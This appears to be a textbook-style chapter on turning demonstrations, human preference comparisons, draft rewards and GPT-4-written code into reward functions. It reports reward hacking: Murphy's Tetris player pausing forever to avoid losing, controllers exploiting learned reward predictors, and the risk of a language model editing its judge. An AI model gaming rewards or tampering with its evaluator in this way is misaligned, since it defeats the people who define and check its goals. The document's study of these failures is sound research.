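A designer who can't say how many points a near miss should score may still be able to play the game well, choose the better of two drives or write a rough draft of the function. Several methods turn these demonstrations, comparisons or drafts into a fitness function or a reward for reinforcement learning. All of them still need a way to judge whether the result is good.

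### From a recording of someone playing

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games with no knowledge of their rules. The program is real, although Murphy presented it at a humorous conference on April Fools' Day.

The console has only 2,048 bytes of general memory, and most games store each important value, such as the player's position or number of lives, in a fixed place in it. Murphy's program reads the whole memory 60 times a second while a person plays. It then looks for numbers that go up, on the assumption that winning always makes some number rise.

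A single number is rarely enough. In Super Mario Bros., the fourth level of world 1 leads to the first level of world 2, so the level number falls although the player has advanced. The program therefore builds lexicographic orderings, which compare two moments by one number and use the next number only to break a tie. If the order is world, level, position, then (2, 1, 10) counts as further on than (1, 4, 180). The program builds an ordering as follows:

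1. It starts with an empty list of memory locations.
2. It looks at successive frames that tie on everything in the list, and finds the locations that never fall between such frames and rise at least once.
3. It adds one of these locations at random and repeats step 2 until none is left.

Players sometimes have to walk backwards round an obstacle, so the program makes many orderings, some from short stretches of the recording and some from frames spaced far apart. Each ordering's weight is how far it rose between the start and the end of the recording, or zero if it fell. A state scores well if the orderings that have risen outweigh those that have fallen.

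The search resembles rolling-horizon evolution. It keeps 40 sequences of button presses, mostly pieced together from ten-frame fragments of the person's play. It simulates them, commits to the best ten frames and repeats. Computing sixteen seconds of play takes about an hour.

| Game | What the program did |
|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | Finished the first level every time and the second in each of about three attempts, then jumped into a pit in the third |
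| Bubble Bobble | Finished more levels than the person had in the recording |
| Pac-Man | Died with 13 dots left, all too far away for any of its sequences to reach |
| The Karate Kid | Lost to the last opponent (winning makes the opponent's health fall, and the orderings only follow numbers that rise) |
| Tetris | Completed no lines and paused the game just before losing |

In Tetris, placing a piece earns a few points, so dropping pieces as fast as possible probably looked like progress. When the pile reached the top and the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused and never resumed. It could pause because Murphy had pressed the start button in his recording to get through the menus. In Bubble Bobble, the program once paused for about a thousand frames until a good sequence turned up at random, and then killed three monsters. Murphy suggests that pauses in that game looked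 like modest progress because some numbers, such as the position in the music, kept rising. The same explanation would fit Tetris.

A recording of somebody playing well shows which numbers rose, but not which of them mattered. It may contain no example of losing. Murphy thinks Mario jumped into the pit because the orderings left out the number of lives, so dying set him back by only one screen.

The fitness function also turned out to matter more than the search. Murphy spent about six weekends trying to get Mario past a ledge in the second level, mostly by tuning the search, but the main fault was a bug that gave too much weight to orderings that started high. After he fixed it, Mario finished the level on the first attempt. In a talk summary, Murphy claims the program works on dozens of games without modification, though he calls some results "hilariously bad".

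### From choices between clips

People could also score the controllers directly, but a search with 40,000 trials would need about 44 hours of their time even at four seconds per trial. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead trained a neural network to predict people's judgements and used its predictions as the reward. Three processes run at the same time:

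1. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the controller, using the predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the controller, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The reward predictor adjusts to fit all the answers so far.

The predictor gives every step a reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of these rewards over the two clips, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

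P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With sums of 3 and 2, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the predictor to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this allowance, a single careless click against a difference of 10 would have a probability of 1 in 22,000 and could badly distort the predictor. The allowance raises that probability to about 5%.

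People made 700 comparisons for each of a set of simulated robot tasks, taking three to five seconds per comparison. Across all the experiments with human raters, each task took between half an hour and five hours of their time. A controller also learned from about an hour of feedback to drive with the flow of traffic, a behaviour that would be hard to express as a formula.

The predictor is still a proxy, and a controller can exploit it. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this, whereas a predictor fitted only at the start has no data on the situations that a better controller reaches. To choose clips, they trained several predictors and asked people to compare the pairs on which these disagreed most, but in some tasks this made the results worse.

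The problem persisted in later work. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined human preference comparisons with recordings of expert play on nine games. Their method outperformed pure imitation on seven of the games, but they also found cases of reward hacking. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats a reward inferred from people's choices as another kind of proxy.

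### From a draft that may be wrong

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed, starts from a function that the designer has already written. It treats this function as evidence about the intended objective and not as its definition. The key assumption is that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The probability of a possible objective w, given the function they wrote, is then

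P(w | function) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · V(w)) / Z(w)

V(w) is how well the resulting behaviour scores under w in the designer's own environment, and β is the designer's assumed reliability. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every function the designer could have written.

For example, a racing designer writes a function with no penalty for driving on grass. Crossing the grass saves time worth 3 points. The designer might think crossing does no harm or might think it deserves a loss of 10 points, and we consider these equally likely before seeing the function. The only other function the designer could have written has the 10-point penalty, and β in the formula is 1.

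| Track the designer had in mind | Chance of writing no penalty if grass is harmless | Chance of writing no penalty if grass deserves −10 | Resulting probability that grass is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walled, with no grass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open, with a short cut across grass | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Both functions produce the same driving on the walled track, so the missing penalty gives no evidence about whether grass is harmful. If the car later meets a grassy short cut, taking it is worth 0.5 · 3 + 0.5 · (−7) = −2 points on average, so the car stays on the road. A controller that simply maximised the written function would cross the grass for 3 points. If the designer had written the function with the open track in mind, they would have seen the car cut the corner, and the missing penalty would be strong evidence that grass is harmless.

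Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world where the designer's environment had grass and dirt but no lava. The test environment added lava, and a robot that followed the written function drove through it. A robot that used inverse reward design and a planner that avoids uncertain outcomes went round the lava.

The method needs a lot of computation, because Z(w) requires knowing how a controller would behave under each function the designer might have written. With evolution, that could mean running a complete search for every alternative. The method also makes a car drive cautiously around anything new, even something harmless like an unfamiliar road surface. Designers can also write functions that fail even in the environment they designed them for, as many of Booth and colleagues' participants did.

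A designer may find it easier to write a simple function for each environment than one that works in all of them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method that takes these separate functions and treats them all as evidence about a single objective.

### From a language model

Language models can write reward functions as program code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 in the following loop:

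1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a controller on each one that runs.
3. A task metric scores the controllers. For many of the tasks, it is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The program records how the metric and each term of the reward changed during training.
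5. GPT-4 receives the best function with these statistics and writes 16 new versions.

The loop stops after five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran it five times per task, producing up to 400 reward functions for each task. The statistics on each reward term help because they can show which term isn't working, whereas the metric only shows how well the controller did overall. When GPT-4 received only the metric, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

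On 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks, Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. The comparison used the same metric that had guided Eureka's search, so it was not a held-out test. The human-written rewards had not been refined by a comparable search, although the training settings favoured them.

Such a metric can miss qualities that people value, as one of Ma and colleagues' own experiments shows. They gave GPT-4 a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran, in place of the statistics. Twenty people then compared videos of the resulting runner with videos of one trained on Eureka's best ordinary reward. A large majority preferred the runner trained using the comments, which was slightly slower but had a safer, steadier gait.

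### Evolving reward functions for driving

Eureka needs a task metric, and Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object in *REvolve* that anyone who could write a good metric for driving could probably write the reward as well. The objection is fair for ordinary traffic but too strong for racing, where lap time is easy to measure yet gives a beginner little guidance.

In the REvolve system, people's judgements replace the metric. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions per generation for seven generations, and each is used to train a separate controller in a driving simulator. To produce a new function, GPT-4 either changes one term of a parent or combines terms from two parents. The population is divided into 13 groups that occasionally exchange functions, and a new function survives if its fitness is at least its group's average. Eureka, by contrast, keeps only the best function of each round.

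The fitness comes from ten raters per generation, who each compare 20 pairs of videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds. That makes 1,400 comparisons in all. Raters also tick boxes for what was good or needs work, and GPT-4 receives these comments with the parent function. The choices feed an Elo rating, the system used for chess players. A function with rating A should beat one with rating B with probability

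E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Each function starts with a rating of 1,500. After each comparison, its rating changes by 32 · (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and E is the result expected from the two functions' ratings. A win against an equally rated opponent adds 16 points, and a win against an opponent rated 100 points higher adds about 20.

Hazra and colleagues compared REvolve with a human driver, with Eureka using the same kind of human feedback, and with a reward that combined four expert-designed terms. The expert reward depended heavily on how its terms were weighted. Across the 17 sets of weights they tried, the score on a hand-written fitness function ranged from 0.26 to 0.65. "Auto" versions of REvolve and Eureka used the hand-written function instead of raters. For the final ranking, new raters compared the best driver from each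 method. The researchers also used the best reward functions to train new controllers from scratch in two unfamiliar environments.

| Driver | Elo rating from new raters | Steps completed in a new landscape (of 1,500) | Steps completed in heavier traffic (of 1,000) | Hand-written fitness in heavier traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,586 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| REvolve | 1,575 | 1,146 | 135 | 0.68 |
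| REvolve Auto | 1,529 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Eureka | 1,499 | 759 | 99 | 0.57 |
| Eureka Auto | 1,411 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Expert reward | 1,397 | 710 | 71 | 0.48 |

REvolve outperformed the other automatic methods wherever Hazra and colleagues tested it, and the new raters provide a partly independent check. In the original environment, REvolve also beat REvolve Auto on the hand-written fitness function, although only REvolve Auto had used that function to select rewards. The comparison uses two runs per method because one generation took 16 graphics processors about 50 hours.

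The last two columns are less encouraging. In heavier traffic, REvolve's driver lasted an average of 135 steps before a collision or speed violation ended the trial, while the human completed all 1,000. Yet the hand-written function gave them similar scores, 0.68 and 0.75. It mostly measures speed and distance from the planned path, so a driver that crashes after a few seconds can still score well. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the controller's vision network sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, which no reward function could fully make up for.

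Both systems used versions of GPT-4 from 2023, and newer language models may write better rewards. But those rewards could still give high scores to unwanted behaviour, like that of the robots in the previous section that flailed their limbs.

### What judges the candidates

A program can do much of the work of writing a fitness function, but success still has to be defined. Each method relies on a different outer judge, meaning whatever decides which candidate function or behaviour is better.

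| Method | Outer judge | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy's orderings | The recording, read on the assumption that rising numbers mean progress | Some numbers rise whatever the player does |
| Learning from comparisons | People watching clips of one or two seconds | A fault may take longer than that to appear |
| Inverse reward design | The designer's choice of a function for a known environment | The designer may have chosen badly even there |
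| Eureka | A hand-written task metric | The metric can leave out something people care about |
| REvolve | Raters watching videos of about half a minute | Rare crashes seldom appear in the videos |

Letting people or language models supply the fitness function is an improvement when judging behaviour is easier than writing a function to score it. Eureka's metric can simply record success, even though that signal is too sparse to train a controller, because the language model supplies the shaping. People who would struggle to choose weights for comfort and safety can usually say which of two drives they would have preferred as a passenger.

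Eureka and REvolve still tune rewards by trial and error, so they run the same risk of fitting the rewards to one learning algorithm. The judge also has to run where the language model can't edit its code.

Human judges have limits too. A driver that crashes once every ten minutes on average has a 94% chance of getting through a 35-second video without a crash, so raters would usually miss the problem. Each function also gets few comparisons. Ten raters with 20 pairs each provide 400 appearances per generation, or at most 25 for each of 16 new functions. A function with a true win rate of 50% will win at least 60% of 25 comparisons about one time in five, so the top-rated function may rank first by luck.

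New raters can correct for the luck, as they did in REvolve's final ranking, but they will overlook the same rare crashes if they watch the same kind of video. Counting collisions per kilometre over thousands of simulated trials would reveal those crashes without anyone having to watch.
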